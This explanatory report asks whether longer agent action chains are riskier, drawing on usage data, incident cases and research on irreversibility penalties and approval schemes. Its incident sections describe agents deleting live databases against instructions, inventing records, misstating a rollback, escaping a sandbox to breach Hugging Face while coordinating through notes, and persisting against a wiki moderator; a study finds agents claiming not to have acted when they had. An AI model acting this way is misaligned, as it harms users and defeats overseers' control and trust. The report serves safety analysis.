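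Incoherence rose with length for all the leading models in the study (Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini), on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Most of these comparisons were between long questions and short ones, and the long ones were harder. But for the programming tasks, Hägele and colleagues also split each task's runs at the median number of actions. The longer runs were more incoherent, although both groups had about the same average score.

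Longer runs of the same task were thus about as successful as shorter ones, but less predictable. Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents and less like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If they are right, longer runs may shift the danger from misalignment towards mistakes more than they change its amount. This is only partly reassuring, because an agent that behaves differently every time is harder to test. 30 good runs are weaker evidence that the 31st will be good, and a rare disaster can go unnoticed in an average score.

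Even this comparison doesn't show that length causes incoherence, because nobody assigned the runs to be long or short. An agent may take more actions because something has already gone wrong. Another of the study's results also suggests that length itself may not be the cause. When the researchers gave models a larger budget for reasoning about science questions, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4, even though models were less consistent when they happened to reason for longer. A similar experiment with actions could turn out differently. All these tasks also had well-defined right answers. Hägele and colleagues worry that if developers train a model on a badly chosen objective, consistent errors will come to dominate as it improves.

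### What a clean experiment would hold fixed

None of these tests changes only the number of actions. A clean experiment would keep the model, harness, permissions and instructions the same, and randomly assign whether the same risky decision comes after a short run or a long one.

Suppose an agent handles refunds for a shop and must ask a manager about any refund above $500. One group of agents receives a $600 request after ten routine requests, and another group receives the same request after 100. If both groups break the rule equally often, longer runs are riskier only because they include more decisions. If the second group breaks it more often, length itself makes the decision riskier. Researchers would also have to control what the first 100 requests contain, because a bad record strongly influences some models.

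Studies would also have to compare equal amounts of work. Suppose every request carries a one-in-10,000 chance of a harmful decision. A run of 100 requests then has about a 1% chance of including one, ten times the chance for a run of ten. But 1,000 requests would lead to an average of 0.1 harmful decisions whether the agent handled them in ten runs of 100 or 100 runs of ten. A study that counted harm per run would find the long runs about ten times as dangerous, even though splitting them up would not reduce the expected number of harmful decisions.

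In everyday use, people choose which jobs to give an agent and how closely to watch it, and both choices may vary with the length of the run. Such an experiment would remove this variation by design, so only data on everyday use can show how they vary.

### How people use agents

Anthropic's February 2026 study uses data from Claude Code, where the company can follow whole sessions, and from its public API, which other firms use to build Claude into their products. The API data covers a far wider range of uses, but the company sees only one tool call at a time.

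Claude Code's median stretch of work stayed at around 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile nearly doubled, from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It rose smoothly across model releases, so Anthropic thinks that growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed alongside better models. From mid-January it fell somewhat. The number of users had doubled since the start of the year, and people may have returned from hobby projects to more tightly defined work. Running time can therefore change with the mix of users, even if the agent stays the same.

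Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's staff doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The models and the users' skill were also changing, so this doesn't show that leaving an agent alone improves its work. But it shows why a simple plot of harm against independence could mislead, since people give more freedom to agents that have performed well.

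Anthropic had Claude score the 998,481 API tool calls for risk and autonomy, each from 1 to 10. A risk score of 1 means that the action would have no consequences if it went wrong, and a 10 means that it could cause substantial harm. A low autonomy score means that the agent appears to be following explicit instructions, and a high score means that it is acting independently. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores.

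| Type of action | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic checks of a system's health | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Cryptocurrency trades for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Automatic meeting reminders | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Fixes to live web applications | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |

An agent with little autonomy can be riskier than one with a lot. An agent that monitors a server decides for itself what to do next, and may do so thousands of times, but it can do little damage. An agent that moves containers of metallic sodium follows instructions closely, but one slip could injure somebody.

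The table does not establish a negative correlation, though, because Anthropic published the groups at the extremes of each scale. The riskiest group listed, which involved hidden code for stealing access keys, scored 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy. Anthropic believes many such calls were security tests, but it cannot tell from the data whether any action, including the cryptocurrency trades, was real or simulated. Across all the groups, few combined high risk with high autonomy, but some did.

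Most of the other totals are reassuring. About 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, though that is still about 8,000 actions in this sample.

### Less supervision on complex tasks

One result in the study supports treating length as a warning sign. On the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, 87% of tool calls had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. The share with none therefore rose from 13% to 33%. If longer chains tend to get less oversight, an error in one is more likely to go unnoticed, even if the agent is no more likely to make one.

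Anthropic offers two explanations for the decline. One is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, which would link the decline directly to length. The other is that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more freedom anyway. Anthropic cannot measure users' experience on the API, so it cannot separate the two explanations. The percentages are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes detected a person's involvement where there was none.

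People can approve fewer of an agent's actions and still keep control of it. New users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its stretches of work compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to have switched from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in. Claude Code also stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic therefore advises against rules that would make people approve every action, and recommends checking whether people are able to intervene.

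Watching an agent can work as well as approving its actions when those actions can be undone. A user who sees an agent rewriting the wrong file can stop it and restore the old version, but seeing it send the wrong email is too late. Programming accounts for nearly half the API calls and almost all of Claude Code's use, and its mistakes are unusually easy to correct because people can test and review software before they release it.

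The study's main limitation is that it scored API calls in isolation, so it cannot show whether risk rises with chain length. Its 0.8% figure for irreversible actions is also little guide to the risk of whole runs. If those actions were spread evenly, a chain of 100 actions would have about a 55% chance of containing at least one. If they were concentrated in a few services that only send emails, most chains of 100 would contain none, and many of the chains that contained one would be very short. Sampling by call also gives a deployment with 1,000 calls a hundred times the weight of one with ten, so the averages describe actions rather than agents.

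The figures date from late 2025 and early 2026, when the best models had time horizons of about five hours rather than a working week. People may now supervise agents differently. Researchers would have to score the actions in complete sessions and compare short sessions with long ones to find out whether longer chains are riskier in practice. Anthropic has such sessions from Claude Code, but these would answer the question for only one product and mostly for programming.

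## How long had agents been acting when they caused real damage?

Incident reports describe the run in which something went wrong, which Anthropic's scores of single tool calls leave out. The best-known cases from 2025 and 2026 include deletions that took seconds and an intrusion that took thousands of actions over several days. But many of the reported lengths cover only the destructive part of a run, and the number of actions before it is usually unknown.

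### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small firm that makes booking software for car-rental companies. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the firm's founder, Jer Crane, recounts that the agent was doing a routine job in a test environment when it ran into a credential that did not match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. This required a token, a code that a program uses in place of a password, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the job. It then sent a single delete request to Railway, the company that hosted the data, and the deletion took nine seconds.

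The harmful part lasted nine seconds. Crane does not say how long the whole run took or how many actions it included, but his account implies at least a few before the deletion, since the agent had to encounter the mismatch, look for a token and open the file that contained it.

Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it also allowed deletions. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine and that it gave access to the whole account. The two disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a more limited token. Crane writes that every Railway token gave the same access, while Abdelwahab replies that more limited ones existed but that Railway had not made the choice obvious. Later retellings are less reliable. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted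 a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, writes that the agent used a key for Amazon's cloud service, which contradicts both Crane and Abdelwahab.

Crane wrote his post the day after the deletion, when he believed his newest usable backup was three months old. Rental customers were arriving to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. But Railway also kept emergency backups at another site. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive both said publicly that Railway restored the data within about 30 minutes once the chief executive got involved. The restoration came on Sunday, two days after the deletion, so a record of the case based on Crane's first post would have listed the loss as permanent.

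### Other sudden deletions

In July 2026, a developer connected Claude Opus 5 to the live database of a personal website and let it run commands on its own. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) relays the developer's account from Reddit. To compare two versions of the database's design, the agent used a tool that needs a scratch database it can empty, but gave it the address of the live one. The tool reset all 22 tables, including those with the site's users and reviews. The agent had created temporary files and run other commands before the single command that did the damage, and the whole episode took about ten minutes. The agent noticed the mistake a few minutes after making it and told the developer. Most of the data was recoverable.

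Another Reddit user reported in September that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. The user has since removed the post, so the evidence is weak. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) adds that the agent had been explicitly told to change only a test copy, but a Windows feature that links one folder to another led it into the real project. An agent that wrote a separate request for each file could not delete about 470 files a second, so this one almost certainly used a few commands or a script. It therefore probably took far fewer actions than it deleted files.

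Cross also reports that William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, lost his syllabus and a year of lecture notes when he gave Claude a page-renumbering task on 4 November 2026. He got them back because Dropbox had kept earlier versions that the agent could not reach.

A single action can also take a long time. In *Claude deleted my one week work!*, a post on a Google developer forum, Saw_Moe quotes an agent admitting that one deletion command had been running for more than 16 minutes and had destroyed a project's source code. The software company Docker describes a single command that erased a developer's entire home folder within seconds during routine maintenance. Both deletions count as one action, but the slower one gave somebody time to notice and stop it.

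The cause of the best-known case of October 2026 is disputed. The Swedish edition of the television competition *The Challenge* lost its finished edit a few weeks before the premiere. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* cites the newspaper Aftonbladet, whose unnamed sources said an agent with access to the production server had deleted it. TV4, the channel that commissioned the programme, investigated and blamed "the human factor" instead of AI. Both accounts could be true if a person gave an agent access it should not have had. A backup had also failed. The raw footage survived, so the editors could cut the season again, but TechRadar's *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere* puts the loss at "hundreds of days" of work. The case is not evidence about length either way without a running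 time or a number of actions.

### Damage that came late

In July 2025, an agent on Replit, a platform for building software, deleted a live database days into a project. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of agent failures, says this happened during a freeze on changes and despite repeated instructions to change nothing. The user, Jason Lemkin, had given that instruction eleven times in capital letters, according to *Production Guardrails for AI*, a page by Galileo, which sells AI safeguards. The agent then invented 4,000 user records to fill the gap. It also told Lemkin that he could not restore the database to an earlier state, but he tried and succeeded.

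The project was long, but the chain that ended in the deletion may have been short, because Lemkin kept intervening. If a limit counts only the actions since the user's last message, the count would have restarted each time he told the agent to stop making changes.

The intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, took far more actions. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. Agents got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems, where they hoped to find answers to the test. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports 17,613 actions over about four and a half days, including about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists 3,779 actions on 9 July and 1,135 on 10 July, or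 about 4,900 before 11 July, when the agents first ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers.

Most of the 17,613 actions failed. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agents ran every destructive command to the cloud systems in a mode that only simulates the result. The agents still obtained internal datasets and login credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the credentials, and found no sign of tampering with public models. These repairs cannot reverse the exposure of private data.

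The start of this incident is hard to date. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) starts its timeline on 12 May, when an agent in training left a note for other agents in a shared store of software packages. The timeline ends 68 days later, on 19 July, when a security alert prompted OpenAI to investigate. The agents did damage long before they reached Hugging Face, when their heavy use of the store caused an outage on 4 July. The 17,613 actions were also spread across many agents, so each agent's own chain was shorter.

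The largely AI-run espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 also needed many linked actions. The people behind it wanted the harm, so they would have been willing to restart an agent that reached a limit.

Harm can also come from many small actions, none of which is serious alone. Townsend (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* that OpenAI's agents made between 15,000 and 18,000 edits to a small German wiki over three months and resisted its moderator's attempts to remove their posts. A moderator can quickly delete one such edit, but these came at a rate of roughly 160 to 200 a day.

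### Would a step limit have stopped them?

The table lists eight of these cases with the length before the damage in a separate column from the length of the harmful part.

| Incident | Length before the damage | Harmful part | Access | Could anyone undo it? | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Days into the project; actions unknown | Deletion of a live database | Live database | Yes | *The Agent Incident Registry*; Galileo |
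| PocketOS, April 2026 | Unknown, but at least a few actions | One request, 9 seconds | Token for the whole hosting account | Yes, after two days | Crane; Abdelwahab; Leib |
| Personal website, July 2026 | Actions unknown; about 10 minutes in all | One command | Live database | Mostly | The developer, through Antipov |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | About 4,900 actions by many agents over two days | About 12,700 actions over two and a half days | None intended; the agents broke out and used exposed credentials | Systems yes, exposure of data no | Hugging Face; OpenAI; noze |
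| German wiki, 2026 | None, since the edits were the harm | 15,000–18,000 edits over three months | A website that others could edit | Unknown | Townsend |
| Project files, September 2026 | Unknown | 48,218 files in 103 seconds | Real project, through a linked folder | Unknown | A deleted post, through TechRadar and Cross |
| Swedish television edit, October 2026 | Unknown | Deletion of a season's edit | Production server | No, but the raw footage survived | Unnamed sources, through Tom's Hardware; TV4 disputes it |
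| Professor's notes, November 2026 | Unknown | Deletion during a page-renumbering task | The professor's files | Yes | Cross |

The reports on the sudden deletions don't include how many actions the agent had taken beforehand, so we can't tell whether a limit on actions would have prevented them. A limit of 100 would have stopped the agent at PocketOS if its delete request was the 300th action of the run, but not if it was the 12th. Even if the limit had stopped the agent, it would have done so by luck, because an agent can run into a mismatched credential at any point in a job. Only a limit of a handful of actions would have been sure to prevent the deletion, and that is too low for most useful work.

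Limits on running time do no better here. Nobody can step in within nine seconds. In the September case, someone who noticed the deletion after a minute and stopped it immediately would have saved only about 20,000 of the 48,218 files, assuming the files were deleted at a steady pace. A delay before deletions take effect would have been more useful at PocketOS. Railway already had a 48-hour delay for deletions that customers made on its website, and after the incident it extended the delay to requests from programs.

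A limit looks most useful in the Hugging Face case. If OpenAI had limited the agents to 1,000 actions in total, they would have had to stop on 9 July, two days before they ran code on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's account also suggests that it would have lost little by stopping them. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. Many agents had already found the answer but kept working for days, without improving their scores, because they wrongly believed that the scoring program also checked how they had found it.

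OpenAI also reports that some agents turned to riskier strategies as they used more reasoning effort. This supports the worry about length better than any of the deletions do. An agent that cannot succeed by permitted means may try forbidden ones, and the longer it is allowed to continue, the more of them it can try. But reasoning effort is not the same as the number of actions. The difficulty of the tasks could also explain part of the pattern, since a task with no known solution takes more effort and leaves fewer honest ways to finish.

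A separate limit on each agent might have achieved much less, because the agents left messages that let one continue where another had stopped, as agents with memory files do across sessions. To count their actions together, OpenAI would have had to know that they were cooperating. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent leaving such messages, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how much the agents were communicating.

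Even a strict limit on edits per run could have been useless for the German wiki. If each run made ten edits, every run would have stayed under a limit of 100, and the moderator would have faced just as many edits. To catch the problem, someone would have had to count the edits to each website across all of OpenAI's runs.

### What incident reports cannot show

Most of the cases in the table involve a sudden deletion, but this doesn't show that short runs are more dangerous, because the reports leave out the runs in which nothing went wrong. Suppose agents complete 950,000 short runs and 50,000 long ones. If one short run in 10,000 does harm and one long run in 1,000 does, short runs will cause 95 incidents and long runs will cause 50. Short runs then account for about two thirds of the incidents, although a long run is ten times as likely to do harm. Anthropic's figures for Claude Code support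 the assumption that most runs are short.

Larger collections have the same gap. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) draws on two public databases with a total of 3,754 records, including duplicates. Both contain publicly reported cases of AI systems causing harm or controversy, and the study excludes cases where an agent caused no actual failure or harm. That is reasonable for its purpose, which is to classify how people's dealings with agents go wrong.

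The failures that become public are not typical either. A sudden loss makes a good story, and Crane's post about a database deleted in nine seconds had more than 6.8 million views within days. Slow or hidden harm can take months to come out. Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026) relays a September New York Times report about at least four further incidents, in which OpenAI's agents had hacked or tried to break into government and university websites. The May attempt happened four months before that report and began with simple requests to retrieve data. If harm from long runs is harder to notice than a missing database, public collections of incidents will underrepresent it.

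Early accounts can overstate or understate what happened. Crane's first post overstated the permanent loss at PocketOS, while *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* (Kobie, 2026) reports that both companies later admitted that incidents with their agents had gone further than first reported. Several accounts also rely on what the agent wrote afterwards. Crane quotes a long "confession" in which the agent lists the rules it broke. It may be accurate, but a model asked to explain itself produces a plausible explanation whether or not it is true, and the agent on Replit was wrong about the rollback.

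Researchers have begun to classify agent incidents more systematically, mostly by cause. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) sorts 199 incidents by setting and root cause. Of these, 72 did harm in real use and 89 were attacks that researchers demonstrated on a product. All but one of the demonstrations involved an adversary, and 76 used prompt injection, in which an attacker plants hidden instructions. But the harm in real use came mostly from the agents' own decisions, as it did at PocketOS. One of the researchers checked the root-cause labels of 30 randomly chosen incidents and agreed with all of them, although a sample of that size can't rule out an error rate of nearly 10%.

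The difference between actual harm and demonstrated attacks matters for any argument about length, because the timing of a successful prompt injection depends on when the agent reads the planted text, while an agent can make a bad decision of its own at any point. *The Agent Incident Registry* therefore records the two separately. It also notes that general databases do not consistently record the features that matter for agents, such as their credentials and tools.

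Other collections record information closer to chain length but don't measure it. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of when courts and regulators can halt AI systems, codes 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database and notes how autonomous each system was. Autonomy is no substitute for a count of actions, because a highly autonomous system can do its damage in one action. Hackmageddon's *Rogue AI Agents* (2026), a public tracker, charts incidents by company, agent, technique and means of entry. The OECD incident monitor's entry on Hugging Face, *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), mentions "thousands of actions", but the phrase comes from an AI-generated summary that gives no exact figure.

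Better reports would require little new data. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep detailed records of what passes between an agent and its tools, and *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) says reports should state whose permissions the agent was using. Anyone with such records could also publish how many actions came before the first harmful one. After the intrusion into its systems, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct the timeline from more than 17,000 logged events within hours. The companies that operate agents would have to count the harmless runs, because a victim's logs contain only the run that did the damage.

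## Is irreversibility a better measure of risk?

Without its hosting company's emergency backups, PocketOS would have lost months of records to the same nine-second deletion. The agent's action chain would have been just as long, but the deletion's irreversibility, or the difficulty of undoing it, would have been greater.

### Degrees of irreversibility

An agent that renames a file can easily change the name back. If it books the wrong flight, it may be able to cancel for a fee. If it emails a patient's records to a stranger, it can't undo the disclosure. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sort actions into five classes by reversibility and suggest a rule for each.

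| Class | What it takes to undo the action | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing, since nothing changed | Act freely |
| Restorable | Putting back a saved copy | Act, then tell the user |
| Compensable | A further action at a known, limited cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| Hard to recover | Help from a person or an outside organisation, or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
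| Irreversible | No remedy exists | Never act alone |

An action counts as restorable only if someone saved the earlier state in full, the agent or its user already has the authority to restore it, and nobody outside has seen the change or acted on it. Because of this last condition, a backup cannot undo a leak.

These conditions depend more on the situation than on the action. Zhang, Schoop and colleagues (2024) began with three simple categories of reversibility in *From Interaction to Impact*, an Apple study of what agents might do on a phone. Twelve experts persuaded them that these were too crude. Some messaging apps let a user retract a message for only two minutes, and an order is easy to cancel until it ships. Waghmare and Sufi found that even closing a browser tab doesn't always belong in the same category. When they reopened a closed tab, Chromium and Firefox restored unsaved text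 from a plain text box, but Safari did not, and none of the three restored text from a more elaborate editor.

Undoing an action can also do damage. In another of their experiments, an agent edited a file and a second writer then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit removed that edit but also erased the second writer's change.

People often disagree about how reversible an action is. The first two annotators in the Apple study agreed on reversibility for 55.5% of actions, and on the overall seriousness of the impact for 95.0%. Part of the gap may be because reversibility had five possible answers and seriousness only three.

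### What an agent can still reach

In planning theory, an action is reversible if a later plan leads back to the state before it. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) distinguishes two cases when outcomes are uncertain. An action is strongly reversible if the plan always leads back, and weakly reversible if it only might. For example, cancelling a hotel booking is weakly reversible if the hotel might give the room to someone else before the agent tries to rebook it.

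Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wanted a number that they could subtract from an agent's reward during training. They define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ]

N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y, E is the average over chance events, and the maximum is over all the ways the agent could behave. The discount factor γ is at most 1. If γ is 1, R is the agent's best chance of ever reaching y. If γ is less than 1, R also reflects how long a reversal takes. For example, a state one step away scores 0.99 if γ is 0.99.

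The simplest penalty is unreachability, 1 − R(s; s′). Here s is the current state and s′ is a baseline, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. Relative reachability instead asks how much the agent has lost across all possible states z:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; z) − R(s; z), 0)

The sum runs over every state, and |S| is the number of states. A state adds to the penalty if it is harder to reach from the current state than from the baseline.

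Suppose a room contains one vase, which can stand on a table, stand on a shelf or lie broken. It starts on the table, and γ is 1.

| What the agent does | States still reachable | Unreachability | Relative reachability penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Table, shelf, broken | 0 | 0 |
| Moves the vase to the shelf | Table, shelf, broken | 0 | 0 |
| Breaks the vase | Broken | 1 | 2/3 |

Both measures allow the move and penalise the breakage, but they differ when there are a hundred vases. Under the unreachability measure, breaking one vase makes the baseline unreachable and already gives the maximum value of 1, so breaking the other 99 adds no penalty. Under relative reachability, one broken vase rules out two thirds of all arrangements, and two rule out eight ninths. The penalty keeps rising but soon flattens out, and going from ten broken vases to a hundred adds less than 0.00002. Relative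 reachability therefore ranks the outcomes correctly but doesn't show how much worse a hundred broken vases are than ten. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people value, which could help.

In one test, on a small board of squares, the agent had to push a box out of its way, either to the side or into a corner where the box would be stuck permanently. The agent could not restore the exact starting position after either push, because moving the box back left the agent on the other side of it. Unreachability therefore penalized both pushes equally, and the agent took the shorter route and trapped the box. With relative reachability, the agent pushed the box to the side.

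The choice of baseline also matters. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to stop other people from changing anything, and in one test it took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a customer could eat it. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, it may rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, collect its reward and then put the vase back to be smashed, since the vase would have broken without it. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoids both problems, but only where doing nothing is harmless. On a winding road, for example, a self-driving car that did nothing would crash and spill its passenger's coffee anyway, so this baseline puts no penalty on careless driving that spills it.

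### Keeping other goals achievable

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, track goals instead of states. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals besides its task and penalises actions that change how well it could achieve them:

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the agent could do at goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. Suppose there are a hundred auxiliary goals, each of which is to keep a different vase whole and is worth 1. The penalty is then 1 for breaking one vase and 100 for breaking all of them at once, so it grows in proportion to the damage.

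That example assumes the designer knows that vases matter, but Turner and colleagues found that this knowledge may not be necessary. In their tests, as few as five randomly generated goals were enough to discourage side effects, because an action that ruins one goal often ruins many others.

Unlike relative reachability, Turner and colleagues' attainable utility preservation penalises gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that disables its own off switch loses nothing and becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, so a penalty for losses alone gives it no reason to leave the switch working. Attainable utility preservation passed all five of Turner and colleagues' tests, and relative reachability passed three. They expect relative reachability to pass all five if it is given their baseline and also counts gains. Krakovna and colleagues caution that penalising gains can hinder changes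 that people want.

Both methods leave the designer to decide how much weight to give the penalty relative to the task reward. The penalty has to be small enough that an agent making an omelette will still break eggs, but large enough that it won't break a vase to take a short cut.

### Approval, previews and staged rollouts

Developers of current agents apply the idea more simply, by requiring a person's approval for actions that are hard to undo. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) includes instructions that let an agent edit files and run tests freely but require it to check with the user before deleting files, overwriting shared work or sending messages. Microsoft's *Define risk-based autonomy and action boundaries* advises full automation only where failures are reversible. It also recommends widening an agent's freedom in stages. At first the agent may only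 propose software changes. Later it may merge low-risk changes that pass automatic checks, and then install new versions on a test system. Even in the last stage, it needs approval to change the live system.

Approval does little good if the user cannot tell what a command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system that first runs the command in an isolated environment and reports what changed. In one case, a command the user had requested was supposed to update a database's structure but also dropped three tables. Claude Code's automatic approval mode allowed it. The preview showed the database shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB, which was enough evidence to block the command, and the agent then made a backup and ran only the update. *Task-State Governance* (2026) applies the same idea to rollbacks by showing the user beforehand which steps the system can restore and which effects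 will remain.

*When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) estimates that 90% of destructive tools run without any confirmation by the server that provides them, although the application running the agent may still ask for confirmation. Even when the server has a confirmation step, the tool can usually run without a human confirming, for instance because the model can supply the confirmation itself.

Systems also differ in how they treat unfamiliar tools. Waghmare and Sufi treat an unknown action as irreversible. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes software for undoing failed work. If the software finds no way to reverse a tool's action, it treats the tool as having no side effects. This default is dangerous because the actions with no known reversal include the irreversible ones.

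The cautious default interrupts people often. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to records of 1,209 harmless runs and found that the agent would have asked for approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. A much cruder rule, asking before any change, would have required 1,895 approvals, so their five classes saved people no work on these tasks.

Refusing irreversible actions outright can interfere more with an agent's work. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) built a system that looks for a sequence of actions that would undo what the agent proposes. It scores the sequence by its weakest step, so one irreversible step brings the score to zero, and it blocks actions that score below 0.8. Across six models and three kinds of customer service, task performance improved in only eight of the 18 combinations. The performance of gpt-oss-120B, one of the stronger models, fell from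 0.455 to 0.213 on retail tasks, where customers often want something that nobody can cleanly reverse. The performance figures measure completed tasks, not how much harm the system prevented.

### Do models notice what they cannot undo?

An agent that reliably recognised irreversible actions could ask for approval only when it mattered. But *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) reports that models may run a command that erases a whole disk, or miss the risk when they see such a command in a record of an agent's work, even though they tend to answer correctly when asked whether it is dangerous.

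*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested 17 models on pairs of nearly identical tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task and decline or query the other. Models correctly held back in 58.5% of cases when the task would have changed something and in 61.8% when it only called for a report. They were evidently no more careful when a task would change something, although many of these changes may have been easy to undo. In 2.6% of the runs where it should have held back, the agent acted and then told the user that it had not.

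The models were particularly weak at ordering their actions. Seven cancelled a customer's flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. An agent that checks the instructions before cancelling takes the same number of actions but doesn't leave the customer without a flight. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) makes the general point that an early irreversible action limits the corrections available later.

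Newer models do better in some situations. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to carry out irreversible actions, such as cancelling a reservation under a given name. The search returned one reservation, with a note that two matched. Of 36 earlier agents, 23 went ahead more than half the time. Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models looked up the second reservation every time and never cancelled.

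Recent models still make mistakes when actions are irreversible in less familiar ways. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) uses puzzles in which an agent can travel back in time once, but whatever it has read stays true, so reading the wrong record can make permanent the fact it needs to change. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna read such a record in a quarter to three quarters of attempts. A reminder attached to every record prevented most of these mistakes, so the models could work out the consequence but often did not do so without prompting.

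### Trivial actions and costly reversals

A good proxy should rank the riskier agent higher, and irreversibility alone often fails to do so. Nobody can unsend a meeting reminder, but a mistaken one hardly matters. The deletion at PocketOS was reversible, yet it did harm before the data was restored. If we ranked agents by their number of irreversible actions, one that sends newsletters would rank above one that could shut down a hospital's computers for a day.

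The usual reply is that irreversibility matters in proportion to what is lost. *Metis AI* (2026) draws on the economists Dixit and Pindyck, who compared an irreversible decision to using up a financial option, because whoever acts now gives up the chance to wait and learn more. That chance is worth almost nothing before sending a meeting reminder and a great deal before deleting the only copy of an experiment. Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation are both attempts to measure the loss. A list of irreversible tools doesn't measure it, so someone still has to judge severity separately.

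Irreversibility is a better measure of risk than chain length when other factors stay the same. If two agents have equal permissions and make the same mistake, the one whose mistake people can undo does no more harm, and usually less. Shortening a chain doesn't guarantee that. According to *Revisable by Design* (2026), a better model cannot make an action it has already taken easier to undo, but developers can, by building tools with an undo function or moving irreversible steps to the end of a job.

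An undo function may also make agents bolder. When Zhao and colleagues made the action reversible for 13 earlier agents, those that had held back acted more often. Of the 12 that acted despite the sign of a second match, 11 told the user about it in at most half of those runs. Users won't undo a mistake they don't know about, and they may discover it too late to undo it.

### What a check can miss

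One can assess irreversibility before an action happens, unlike the final length of a run. Osogami objected to measures of this kind because nobody can fully describe the state of the open world. For ordinary damage, a check can be limited to narrower questions: whether a complete copy exists, whether its owner can restore it, and whether anyone outside will see the change. If an answer is unknown, the check can treat the action as irreversible. But it may miss hidden consequences, such as a payment triggered automatically by a change to a customer's record. It also offers little protection against the global catastrophes that concern Osogami, because nobody knows which questions to ask about them.

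Leaks are harder to catch than deletions because the original data stay where they were. Waghmare and Sufi classify any deliberate disclosure to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the message. Under their rule for whole runs, an agent that has read data needs approval for any later action that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. They tested this rule on 29 recorded attacks in which they could identify the harmful action. It would have required approval for all 29, compared with 18 for the rule of asking before every change. All 11 additional cases depended on treating opening a web page as a possible leak, which is reasonable because a web address can carry data to whoever runs the site.

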